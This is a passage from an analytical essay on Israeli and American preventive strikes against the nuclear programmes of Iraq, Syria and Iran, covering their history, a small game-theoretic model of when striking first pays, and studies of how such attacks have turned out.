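Jafar put most of his effort into electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The US government had since declassified much of the technology. The main equipment was not on export-control lists, and Iraqi engineers could make big, stationary parts more easily than fast-spinning ones. But the method needed a great many workers and wasted uranium.

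Iraq separated its first uranium in January 1986, more than four years after deciding to try. In April 1987 it hired a Yugoslav firm to build the main plant at al-Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, for about $110 million. The power lines ran underground to hide how much electricity the plant used. Iraq built a copy at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometres from Baghdad, so that one plant might survive if an enemy found and bombed the other. Only Iraqi workers built the second plant.

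Al-Tarmiya's designers expected it to produce about 13 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, a little less than the 15 kilograms Iraq wanted for its first bomb. But the separators broke down constantly. In November 1990, the best month according to Iraq's first declaration, the eight working separators produced about 150 grams of uranium enriched to roughly 4%, which Albright calculates was 5% of what they should have produced. In total, Iraq's electromagnetic separators produced about 1.3 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, containing about 73 grams of uranium-235, or 0.5% of the amount needed for a bomb.

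### Staff, money and delays

Reiter writes that Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The weapons inspector David Kay gave the same figure of 7,000 to the US Senate in October 1991, along with 20,000 other workers. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, which reports this testimony, says the cost was first estimated at $5 billion and later at twice that. These are rough outside estimates, but the programme clearly grew enormously.

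The raid explains the start of this growth better than its size. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq did not take serious steps to build up a nuclear infrastructure until close to the end of its war with Iran, which ended in August 1988. A team under Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, did not begin studying what a weapon would require until April 1987, and Iraq dated its formal decision to build one to 1988. If anger at Israel had been enough to drive the programme, Saddam would probably not have waited six years to spend heavily on it.

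The war with Iran and the five competing methods both delayed the programme. Jafar and Mahdi Obeidi, who led the gaseous-diffusion group, quarrelled so badly that in August 1987 Obeidi's team moved to a separate site at Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad, and began reporting to Kamel. There it took up centrifuges, which Iraq had rejected in 1981 as too difficult. A year later German engineers began bringing European centrifuge designs to Baghdad, and the group made quick progress with their help. Albright considers the centrifuge work Iraq's most successful attempt to make bomb material, though it had been under way for barely three years when the Gulf War stopped it.

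Al-Tarmiya also lacked trained staff. Khidhir Hamza, the scientist who later defected, told Albright that Jafar's team had produced a few grams of more highly enriched uranium in 1989 as a trick to quiet its critics. Hamza is not an entirely reliable witness, but Iraqi records do show brief production of such material that year and none afterwards.

### The crash programme of 1990

Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990, when his enrichment plants were still years from producing enough uranium for a bomb. Within weeks Kamel ordered the nuclear scientists to take the uranium out of Iraq's safeguarded reactor fuel and finish a weapon in six months. In 1979 American analysts had described such an open violation of safeguards as a last resort.

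Iraq had 175 fuel elements available, containing 39.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 84% on average. Most had come from the Soviet Union, and the other 39 were French, the same number that France had delivered in 1980. Israel's strike had destroyed Osirak but not this fuel or the small reactor next door.

Workers converted a French-built laboratory at Tuwaitha to dissolve the fuel elements and extract the uranium. It was ready just before the American-led bombing campaign began on 17 January 1991. By then the workers had cut the ends off one French element but had not recovered any uranium. Inspectors later estimated that Iraq could have completed an explosive device between the middle and the end of 1991. Iraq still had to perfect the explosive lenses that squeeze the uranium, build a device to start the chain reaction, and turn the uranium into bomb parts. The design was also about 120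 centimetres wide, too big for Iraq's al-Hussein missile, and losses in processing would probably have left enough uranium for only one bomb.

Braut-Hegghammer writes that Iraq "stood on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability" a decade after the raid. This is fair if it counts the crash programme, but would overstate Iraq's progress on enrichment alone. The crash programme drew its weapon designers from the programme that Iraq set up after the raid, while its uranium was foreign fuel under inspection, some of which had been in Iraq since before the raid.

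If Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, Iraq's own plants would probably have produced enough uranium for nuclear weapons. Albright projects enough for a first weapon by 1995 and for almost 20 by the end of the century. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* also forecast a small arsenal by the mid-1990s. Both assume that Iraq would have solved its technical problems. The head of the centrifuge programme, who had an interest in playing down its progress, told Albright that 1,000 centrifuges would not have been running before 1997 or 1998.

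### What Saddam wanted a bomb for

American forces captured millions of Iraqi state records in and after 2003, including transcripts of Saddam's private meetings. The historian Hal Brands and his co-author David Palkki used them to find out why Saddam wanted nuclear weapons. In June 1978 Saddam said that Israel could halt advancing Arab armies by threatening to use a nuclear bomb if the Arabs had none. If Iraq had one too, it could answer that "the Arab atom will finish you off", and the two sides would have to fight with conventional forces.

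In March 1979 Saddam Hussein told senior officials that he wanted a long "patient war" to take back the land Israel had captured in 1967. He believed the Arabs would win such a war because they had larger armies and could bear more casualties. He suggested asking the Soviet Union for a bomb and said "we only want one weapon", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011), Brands's summary of the research.

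Brands and Palkki conclude from these records, in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), that Saddam wanted the bomb mainly for offensive purposes, but also for protection from Israel and Iran. Brands remarks that Saddam's private statements made a better case for a preventive Israeli attack than Israeli officials made in public. A study from Marine Corps University gives more weight to regional threats and to Saddam's hope that a bomb would strengthen his regime at home and his standing among Arabs.

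Saddam's plan was badly thought out. He did not explain how Iraq would supply an army on the far side of Syria or Jordan, or why Israel would not use its nuclear weapons while it was losing territory. But he acted on a similar idea in 1991, when he fired about 40 conventional Scud missiles at Israel, relying on his chemical weapons to deter a nuclear response. Iraq aimed at least one missile with cement in its warhead at Dimona, and described the attack on the site as revenge for Osirak, the kind of retaliation Shimon Peres had feared.

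Brands and Palkki's findings are compatible with Braut-Hegghammer's, because they studied what Saddam hoped to do with a bomb and she studied whether anyone was building one. The records and her interviews indicate that Saddam had wanted the weapon since at least 1978, but that Iraq's scientific establishment had no organised plan to build it. His ambition matters for judging the raid, because he might eventually have started a secret programme even if Israel had not attacked.

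### Would an intact Osirak have given Saddam a bomb?

Defenders of the Osirak raid say that without it Saddam Hussein would have had nuclear weapons when he invaded Kuwait. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, argued that the raid delayed Iraq just long enough for the Gulf War to end the programme. Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak said in 2002 that the delay had been as much as 15 years. Jeremy Tamsett gives the fullest version of the argument, reasoning that the loss of Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult.

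The table compares three histories up to August 1990. It assumes that Saddam would have invaded Kuwait in all of them. This is far from certain, because a nuclear-armed Iraq, or one with no weapons programme, might have behaved differently.

| | No strike, safeguards continue | No strike, Iraq diverts plutonium | The strike as it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Grams at most | Up to 18 kg at 2 kg a year, if nobody noticed | About 5 grams |
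| Foreign highly enriched uranium | About 40 kg, perhaps more | About 40 kg, perhaps more | About 40 kg |
| Secret enrichment | Probably later and smaller | Less needed | Under way from 1982, first bomb's worth about 1995 |
| Best evidence | Jafar on the raid as a catalyst, and France's control of the fuel | Saddam's remarks of 1978–79 and the crash programme | Iraqi documents and the inspections after 1991 |

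Reiter thinks Iraq would have got nothing useful from Osirak under continued safeguards, for the reasons given above. He accepts that good inspections might eventually have driven Saddam to enrich uranium in secret, but argues that the raid led him to do so anyway, and probably sooner. Jafar's testimony supports Reiter on the timing, though how much sooner is guesswork. Iraq was fighting Iran throughout these years and delayed heavy spending even after the raid gave Saddam a motive.

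The best evidence for the second scenario, in which Iraq diverts plutonium, is that Saddam broke his safeguards commitments when he thought it worth the risk. He did so with uranium in the crash programme. Iraqi scientists had also irradiated home-made fuel in the Soviet-built reactor and separated only 2.7 grams of plutonium, in violation of the safeguards agreement. Critics of Osirak had feared that Iraq would use it in the same way.

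Iraq extracted about 5 grams of plutonium altogether, including some from fuel exempt from safeguards. A significant quantity, roughly the amount needed for a bomb, is 1,600 times as much. To produce that much, Iraq would have had to make plutonium secretly for at least four years in front of French technicians, while France supplied up to twice the normal amount of fuel. It would also have needed a much larger operation to separate the plutonium. Iraq might have expanded its separation work if it had had a reactor that justified the effort, though it would also have had to hide the larger plant. Expelling the French and the inspectors would have been quicker, but Iraq needed French weapons for its war with Iran.

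Tamsett suggests that Iraq could have spent its enrichment money on a secret reactor instead. Iraq began designing one in 1985, a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor called Project 182 that could have made 8 to 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. The project stopped at the design stage in 1988, partly because Iraq had no heavy water. The designers had counted on salvaging pumps and heat exchangers from the ruins of Osirak, so an intact Osirak might have made the secret reactor harder to build.

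Reiter also argues, less convincingly, that Iraq had not solved the problems of bomb design by 1991 and so would have had no weapon even with plenty of plutonium. But Iraq told inspectors that it decided in 1988 to design a weapon because it expected to have enriched uranium within a few years. If Iraq had been expecting plutonium in 1984, the designers would presumably have started earlier.

A better argument for the raid is that it may have kept Iraq from getting more highly enriched fuel. If Osirak had been running, France might have sent more 93% enriched uranium, and Saddam could have seized it with the rest in August 1990. One more load of about 12 kilograms might have been enough for a second bomb. This depends on France still supplying such fuel in the late 1980s, and Iraq's scientists would also have had to finish their design before the bombing began in January 1991.

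Without the raid, Iraq would therefore most likely have had no bomb in 1990, just as it had none after the raid. Israel removed a small chance that Saddam would get a few kilograms of plutonium during the 1980s, but encouraged a larger programme that might have armed him in the mid-1990s. Whether the raid was worthwhile depends on a war over Kuwait that nobody in Begin's cabinet could have foreseen.

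### What the 1991 war contributed

American and allied aircraft did far more damage in 1991 than Israel had in 1981. They wrecked much of Tuwaitha and the plants at al-Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, and hit a uranium works near Mosul and the weapons-design centre at al-Athir. But they missed the centrifuge centre at Rashdiya and a planned centrifuge factory at al-Furat, because the coalition did not know these sites existed.

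Iraq tried to continue its nuclear programme after the bombing ended. By early June its engineers had written plans to rebuild the fuel-processing line at al-Tarmiya, and Kamel was having documents and equipment moved out of the inspectors' reach. Albright thinks a chance visit to al-Tarmiya by IAEA inspectors in late May halted the plan. The inspectors had powers that no inspector had before the war, because Security Council Resolution 687 had made Iraq's disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. When they seized parts of the electromagnetic separators that summer, Iraq admitted to its enrichment programme. It concealed the importance of Rashdiya until Kamel defected in 1995, then handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents.

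The IAEA removed all the weapons-usable uranium and plutonium from Iraq and found no sign that Iraq had succeeded in making a weapon, according to a document published by the Acronym Institute. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam ended the programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it, although he tried to keep his scientists together. Bombing interrupted the programme, but ending it took a lost war, sanctions and years of intrusive inspections, none of which were available to Israel after its 1981 raid.

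### Why Syria did not build another reactor

After losing his reactor, Bashar al-Assad still had a stock of finished fuel for a new one, which Saddam had lacked after losing his. The hidden store that IAEA inspectors entered in 2026 held 55 tonnes of fuel rods, about enough to fill another reactor like al-Kibar once. They also found graphite elsewhere. Israel had destroyed the reactor but left most of what Syria needed to supply it, and apparently did not find the store for about 17 years.

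These rods of natural uranium were much less dangerous than the enriched fuel left in Iraq, which Iraq could have turned into a bomb without a reactor. The store also does not prove that Assad was planning a second reactor. He may have kept the rods for one, or because handing them over would have meant admitting to the first reactor.

Losing North Korean help is the most plausible reason Assad did not rebuild, since Syria had no experience with reactors of this kind and could hardly have found another supplier. After the United States published its evidence, trying again would have been riskier for both Syria and North Korea. Any large new building near a river would have drawn satellite surveillance, and from 2008 the IAEA was questioning Syria about sites it had already used.

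Money may have mattered too, though the evidence is thin. If Iran helped pay for al-Kibar, as Ronen Bergman claims, then Syria could not easily afford even one reactor, but his claim rests on disputed intelligence. Saddam had far more oil income, at least until the war with Iran cut his exports.

The civil war began in March 2011, so it cannot explain why Syria did not rebuild in the first three and a half years after the raid. But it would have stopped almost any replacement reactor. Al-Kibar had taken about six years to build. If Assad had started again the day after the raid and kept to the same pace, he would have finished in 2013, when much of the country was already out of his control.

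### Would Islamic State have captured a reactor?

Islamic State overran most of Deir ez-Zor province in 2014 and held the area around al-Kibar until 2017. Defenders of the 2007 raid often argue that Israel kept the group from capturing a reactor. This is a good reason to be glad the reactor was gone, but the argument depends on several assumptions about the years between 2007 and 2014.

This argument assumes that nobody else would have dealt with the reactor between 2007 and 2014. President Bush had proposed an ultimatum backed by the threat of bombing, and Israel or the United States could have attacked later, though that would have risked spreading radioactive material. The argument also assumes that Assad would have lost the site with the fuel still in it. He might have shut the reactor down and moved the fuel, or had his forces defend the site as stubbornly as his garrison in the city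 of Deir ez-Zor, which held out under siege until 2017.

If Islamic State had captured the reactor, the main danger would have been contamination. The group could have threatened to blow up the core, or fighting could have set fire to the fuel and spread radioactive smoke along the Euphrates. The group could not have used the reactor to make a nuclear weapon, because it had no means of reprocessing the fuel.

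Assad would have been a greater worry than Islamic State. At the rates Albright gives for Yongbyon, a 50-tonne core would have held about 13 to 15 kilograms of plutonium after two or three years, before the civil war began. If Syria had also completed its planned reprocessing, Assad might have entered the war with enough plutonium for two or more bombs. Like the Islamic State scenario, this assumes that Syria could have finished the work in time, which nobody has shown, but it requires fewer coincidences.

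Waiting for the Syrian regime to fall would have been a poor alternative to the strike. Amos Yadlin's INSS article lists regime change among the things that might solve the problem without an attack, but the Syrian regime did not fall until December 2024, 17 years after the reactor was nearly ready to run.

### Why the two countries reacted differently

In a policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer offers a hypothesis to explain why states respond differently to such attacks. A state with very little nuclear industry may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, and may have trouble finding new suppliers. One with more scientists and equipment can recover faster, and the attack gives its leaders a reason to want a deterrent. Other researchers have since tested broader patterns statistically.

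Iraq had trained physicists, several foreign suppliers and a ruler willing to pay for five uranium enrichment methods at once. After losing the reactor, it could switch to a technology that needed no single large import. Syria was closer to producing plutonium on the day of the attack than Iraq had been in 1981, and by then or soon afterwards it could make reactor fuel by the tonne. But it seems to have lacked the ability to design and build a reactor without North Korea.

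Publicity about the two strikes also had opposite effects on outside scrutiny. Osirak's destruction was public knowledge and Iraq's remaining declared reactors kept passing inspections, so foreign agencies had little reason to search for an enrichment programme. In Syria, a search for whatever else Assad had hidden began after the Americans explained the raid.

Finally, Iraq had much more time than Syria. At the end of 1984, three and a half years after the raid on Osirak, Jafar's team had not separated any uranium and the outside world knew nothing of its work. If a civil war had broken out in Iraq then, historians might now cite Osirak as an unqualified success. Syria's inactivity between the 2007 strike and the start of its civil war in 2011 would mean little by itself, because that period was just as short. It is more convincing because inspectors have had free access across the country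 since Assad fell, and the undeclared sites they have reported are all connected to the reactor that Israel bombed.

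## When striking first pays and how often it has worked

Two raids with such different results cannot show when preventive strikes succeed. Political scientists have modelled when a state gains by attacking a rival before it grows stronger, and compared the attacks governments have made on nuclear programmes since 1942. Iran is now the hardest case because its enrichment plants, which Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, were more numerous and better protected than Israel's targets in Iraq and Syria.

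### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides want. If two governments could foresee how a war would end, they could divide what they were disputing accordingly and avoid the destruction. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives several reasons why they sometimes fail to do this. One is the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, which gives its rival a reason to fight now.

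In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that a state that is weak today but expects to become strong can avoid an immediate war only by offering its rival at least as much as the rival could win by attacking at once. It can give up everything in dispute this year and promise further concessions later. But once it is strong, it could get better terms by threatening war, and no higher authority would hold it to the old ones. The rival therefore disregards the rising state's promise to accept less than it could then win by war. If what remains of the offer is too small, the rival attacks, although both states would have done better if the promise had been kept.

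The Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman described a commitment problem when he objected that Iraq could leave the NPT on three months' notice. Iraq could accept inspections while its programme was weak, but it could not bind itself to keep accepting them once it had what it needed for a bomb.

Powell applies the same reasoning to preemptive attacks. When striking first brings a large advantage, a government that keeps negotiating gives its enemy the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. He writes that a government may also attack for a separate reason, because deterring a rival year after year can cost more than trying to remove the threat once. That motive would have been strong for Israeli leaders in 1981, who doubted that deterrence against Saddam Hussein would hold.

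### A small model

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 each year. One is stronger now but declining. If it goes to war, it wins the whole prize for good with probability p1 if it fights today, or a lower probability p2 if it fights next year or later, and otherwise gets nothing. War reduces its payoff by c whenever it fights. The discount factor d measures how much it values the future. If d is 0.9, a prize of 1 next year is worth 0.9 today, and holding the prize for ever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − d), which is 10. The allied penalty, s, is the loss of arms, money, votes or standing that the attacker's friends impose on it for striking.

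An attack now is worth p1 ÷ (1 − d) − c − s. If the declining state waits, it keeps the whole prize this year, because its rival is still weak enough to concede it. From next year it gets only what a war would bring it by then. It therefore strikes if:

**p1 ÷ (1 − d) − c − s > 1 + d × [p2 ÷ (1 − d) − c]**

Suppose the attacker's current chance of winning (p1) and the discount factor (d) are both 0.9, and war reduces the attacker's payoff by 1. Without a penalty, attacking now is worth 9 − 1 = 8. If the chance of winning will fall to 0.4, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × (4 − 1) = 3.7, so it takes a penalty of at least 4.3 to deter the attack. If the chance will fall only to 0.85, waiting is worth 7.75 and a penalty of 0.25 is enough.

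This formula is pessimistic about peace because it assumes that the rising state, once strong, will keep everything the two sides save by not fighting. Powell works out the best the declining state could hope for by assuming that the rising state takes only what it could get from a war and leaves its rival the rest. The table shows both versions, assuming that the rising state would also lose 1 by fighting.

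| Chance of winning later (0.9 now) | Penalty needed if the rising state drives the hardest bargain | Penalty needed on Powell's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

The numbers are invented, but in both columns mild penalties restrain an attacker only when the feared shift in power is small. Holding the prize forever is worth 10, so a penalty of 4.3 equals 43% of everything at stake. Reagan's delay in delivering four fighter jets in 1981 was a far smaller penalty to a government that believed its country's survival was in question. A penalty also restrains an attacker only if the attacker expects it, and Begin had little reason to expect a heavy one.

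Acquiring a nuclear weapon is the clearest example of a limited military change that greatly shifts the balance of power. Levy argues in *Preventive War* that limited shifts are most likely to provoke an attack when they cross a threshold such as this one, and he gives Osirak and al-Kibar as examples.

How much a war would destroy also matters. Powell shows that when two states value the future almost as much as the present, war becomes certain if the shift in the chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the prize that survives a war, exceeds the share that war destroys. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the shift must exceed 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, no shift is large enough. This helps explain why an air raid on a single unfuelled reactor is more tempting than an invasion, provided the victim does not retaliate.

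### Strikes that only delay

The model assumes that a successful war settles the dispute for good, but after a raid on a reactor the target can rebuild or try another method, as Iraq did. A raid might postpone the shift by only three years, during which the attacker keeps the whole prize. If the attacker's later chance of winning is 0.4, those three years are worth about 1.7 to it today. Subtracting 1 for the losses from the attack, as before, leaves a net gain of about 0.7. A penalty of that size is enough to deter the raid, compared with 4.3 for an attack that ends the dispute. If the delay is ten years, the penalty needed is about 3.1.

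Allies therefore have most influence over an attacker that expects to gain only a little time. Their influence depends largely on how long a delay the government expects when it decides whether to strike, and governments can be too optimistic. Ehud Barak's figure of up to 15 years for Osirak would make that raid look far more attractive than it does in light of the programme Iraq built afterwards. But an attacker usually loses much less in a raid than in a war. If the losses from the attack in the example were 0.1 instead of 1, the penalty needed to prevent it would rise from 0.7 to 1.6.

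### Doubt about whether the rival is arming

In the model, the rising state grows stronger whatever it does, as a country with a fast-growing economy might, but a state has to choose to build a bomb. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from such military investments. They show that if a rival can see the investment perfectly, peace follows, because the state knows that arming would bring an attack and does not arm. The danger arises when the rival may fail to detect the investment, because the state may then hope to finish in secret and present its new strength as a *fait accompli*. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

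The political scientist David Lake, in a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva, called the time lag the model's key innovation. New military investments take a while to improve a state's chances in war, and a rival can attack in the meantime. The lag is unusually long for a plutonium reactor. Even al-Kibar would have had to run for more than a year to produce one significant quantity of plutonium.

Al-Kibar fits this theory well, because Syria hid the reactor and Israel attacked while American analysts still had low confidence that there was a weapons programme. Osirak fits less well, because the reactor was publicly known and inspectors had counted its fuel. Even so, Israel could not know how Iraq would use the reactor in later years. Openness about a facility does not remove that doubt if the facility has both civilian and military uses.

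The small model can include such doubt. Suppose the attacker's chance of winning will fall from 0.9 to 0.4 if the rival is arming and stay at 0.9 if it is not. With no allied penalty, an attack is worthwhile under the bleak formula once the probability that the rival is arming passes about 4%. Under Powell's more optimistic assumption, the threshold is about 44%. Two governments with the same intelligence can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to attack, because they expect different treatment from the rival once it has the weapon. Bush and Olmert had the same photographs in 2007, but only Olmert's country was within reach of a Syrian bomb.

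### The record since 1942

After the al-Kibar raid, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began looking for every attack on a nuclear programme since 1941 and every occasion on which a government seriously considered one (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012, *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*). They counted consideration as serious if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised a strike that never happened, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private. The table groups the main attacks that Fuhrmann describes in his survey.

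| Date | Attacker and target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Allies: heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway | First commando raid failed; bombing in 1943 cost a few months' production; saboteurs then sank a ferry carrying heavy water |
| 1980 | Iran: Osirak | Minor damage |
| 1981 | Israel: Osirak | Reactor destroyed |
| From 1984 | Iraq: unfinished power station at Bushehr, Iran | Varying damage in several raids |
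| 1991 | United States: Iraqi nuclear sites | Heavy damage, but many bombs missed and some sites were unknown |
| 1993 | United States: Zaafaraniyah, Iraq | Missiles hit a plant linked to electromagnetic separation |
| 1998 | United States and Britain: Iraq | Apparently one plant relevant to the nuclear programme |
| 2007 | Israel: al-Kibar | Reactor destroyed |

Governments have also dropped many plans for preventive strikes. In the early 1960s, President John F. Kennedy's officials discussed using tactical nuclear weapons against China's nuclear plants, or sending in Taiwanese saboteurs. Egypt planned to destroy Dimona during the 1967 crisis. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant, but Washington did not take up the idea. Indian prime ministers considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta several times in the 1980s.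 Indira Gandhi approved one raid, but India called it off at the last minute. The United States prepared to risk a war over North Korea's nuclear programme in 1994 before the two countries reached a deal.

### What predicts an attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), a statistical study using data up to 2000, found that states are more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or to consider it, if they have already fought the country concerned, if its government is highly autocratic, and if the two have divergent foreign-policy interests.

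Israel's 2007 raid on Syria came after the data end, but it fits all of these findings. The two countries had fought in 1967 and 1973, and Syria was a dictatorship under the Assad family. By contrast, Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors. Algeria may also have wanted nuclear weapons and was among the last states to consider normal relations with Israel, but the two countries had never fought a major war.

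Fuhrmann attributes the finding about autocracies to the weaker restraints on their leaders. Courts and legislatures can hold a democratic government to its agreements, while a dictator may be able to abandon one overnight. This resembles the commitment problem, but it has more to do with other governments' fears than with how dictators actually behave. Fuhrmann and Kreps think such fears tend to be exaggerated.

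In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same estimate for earlier violent conflict, 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The link is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Rerunning the analysis cannot show whether the list of cases is complete, and governments have strong reasons to hide plans they abandoned.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation does not deter states from attacking and that fear of international condemnation does not appear to influence them. But Fuhrmann's survey includes governments that held back for such reasons. India left Kahuta alone partly because its officials feared that "the international community would condemn us". The expected military consequences helped dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea. In 2007 Bush turned down Olmert's request partly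 because he expected severe "blowback".

The statistical result does not prove that penalties are useless. Attacks on nuclear programmes are rare, and a real effect can easily go undetected in a small sample. A government that plans a strike and then drops it for fear of condemnation still counts as having considered one. Penalties have also usually been light, so the data contain little evidence about heavy ones. In the model, light penalties make no difference when the feared shift is large, which is when governments consider bombing.

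Sobek, Foster and Robison studied armed conflict more broadly. They reasoned that a weapons programme would slowly change a state's bargaining position, giving its rivals time to settle old grievances by force before the programme is complete. Their comparison of many countries supported this expectation.

### What the attacks achieved

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011), a companion study of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, found that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's progress towards a weapon. Wartime raids caused less delay, because aircraft missed their targets or the attackers did not know where the important sites were.

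The evidence on peacetime attacks is thin. Of the 16 attacks Fuhrmann and Kreps count, only Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria took place in peacetime, so the favourable part of the finding depends on two cases. Syria did not build a second reactor, but the raid on Iraq removed one route to a bomb and encouraged a larger secret programme. It is also not always clear that an attack delayed anything. Fuhrmann writes that the 1993 missile strike significantly curtailed Iraq's electromagnetic separation programme, yet the Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Saddam had ended his nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

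Fuhrmann and Kreps mention that a strike can help indirectly by making foreign suppliers less willing to assist. Their example is France, which refused to aid Iraq's nuclear programme after 1981, though Syria's loss of North Korean help may be a better one.

Kreps and Fuhrmann also noticed that the attacks which delayed a programme have the least legal justification, and so are the most likely to be condemned. These attacks came well before the nuclear threat was imminent, when the target still depended on one or two vulnerable sites. An attacker that waits for better evidence has a stronger case, but by then the target may have more sites, more trained staff, and uranium or plutonium that it can move.

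### Israel and the United States bomb Iran

In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. They also thought an attack was unlikely to work, because Iran had spread its programme over several places, might have secret plants, needed little foreign help and had enough skilled people to rebuild fairly quickly.

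The first forecast held for more than a decade. Then in 2024 Israel and Iran attacked each other directly, and in June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The two authors had said that prior conflict was the missing condition. It was now present, but Iran's nuclear programme had also advanced. The IAEA estimates that before the June attack Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

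By the time of the attack, Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb within a week, according to CSIS's *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran*, but it had apparently not decided to do so. In March 2025, American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was "not building a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. Grossi said on 17 June that the IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

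Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman. Its aircraft could damage much of the nuclear programme, but not the enrichment plant at Fordow, which is too deep underground for Israeli weapons. The United States joined the attack on 22 June. Its B-2 bombers dropped 14 Massive Ordnance Penetrators, the first use of the 30,000-pound weapon, which is the largest conventional bomb in the American arsenal. American forces also fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at the enrichment site at Natanz and the complex at Isfahan. According to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, Iran had declared all three sites and the IAEA had them under safeguards.

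Iran had hoped to benefit from being close to a bomb without building one. A country in that position can threaten to build the bomb if others press it too hard. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) gives reasons why such threats might have worked, including Iran's advanced capability and the difficulty of destroying its programme from the air. The paper still judges the strategy a failure because it brought on the attack Iran had wanted to avoid, but argues that this outcome was not inevitable.

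The commitment problem suggests that being close to a bomb is risky because a shorter last step gives a rival less warning and makes a promise not to take that step less credible. Braut-Hegghammer observed in her 2011 Belfer Center brief that states had so far attacked enemies suspected of developing a nuclear option and left alone those on the threshold of a weapon. Israel and the United States broke that pattern in 2025.

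### The uranium that inspectors cannot find

Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. No inspector has been inside them since. The damage would have been a severe setback if Iran had depended on plants alone, as Syria depended on one reactor.

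But Iran already had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, containing up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly enough for one weapon, is 25 kilograms, so the stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Saddam's crash programme of 1990 had about 33 kilograms of uranium-235, an eighth as much. Iran has not said what happened to its stock, and Murphy reports that nobody outside Iran knows how much remains. Some may be under rubble, and Iran may have moved some before or after the bombing.

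Destroying a uranium enrichment programme is a different task from the one Israel faced at Osirak and al-Kibar. Reactors cannot be moved, and Israel destroyed both before they had made any plutonium. Trucks can carry enriched uranium, so a government can lose every building in its programme and keep the most valuable product. Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is complete by the time it reaches 60%, so a small plant could do the rest.

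Iran may have such a plant. On 12 June 2025 it declared a new enrichment facility at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report of 13 November 2026, in which the agency told its members that it did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network targeted in June 2025, but a senior diplomat said even this was uncertain. The plant is almost exactly the kind of unknown site Fuhrmann and Kreps had warned about.

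Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities were among the places hit in the war that followed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The two governments may have had other aims in that war, but they had not treated the strikes of 2025, only eight months earlier, as a lasting solution.

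In November 2026 Grossi told the IAEA's board that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power station in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They said the agency had lacked reliable knowledge of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, and that no technical obstacle kept inspectors away. Iran replied that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is* (2026), but that it was firmly committed to resuming its safeguards obligations once conditions allowed.

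Iran has an obvious interest in keeping its rivals guessing, but its complaint has some merit, because inspectors' reports on where the uranium is would also help anyone planning to bomb it. Yet the longer inspectors stay away, the more the United States and Israel have to rely on suspicion, which makes another attack likely. Before June 2025, foreign governments knew how much enriched uranium Iran had declared and where it was. The bombing weakened Iran's programme but made it much less visible, and Debs and Monteiro expect states to attack on poor evidence under those conditions.

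### Whether the strikes made an Iranian bomb less likely

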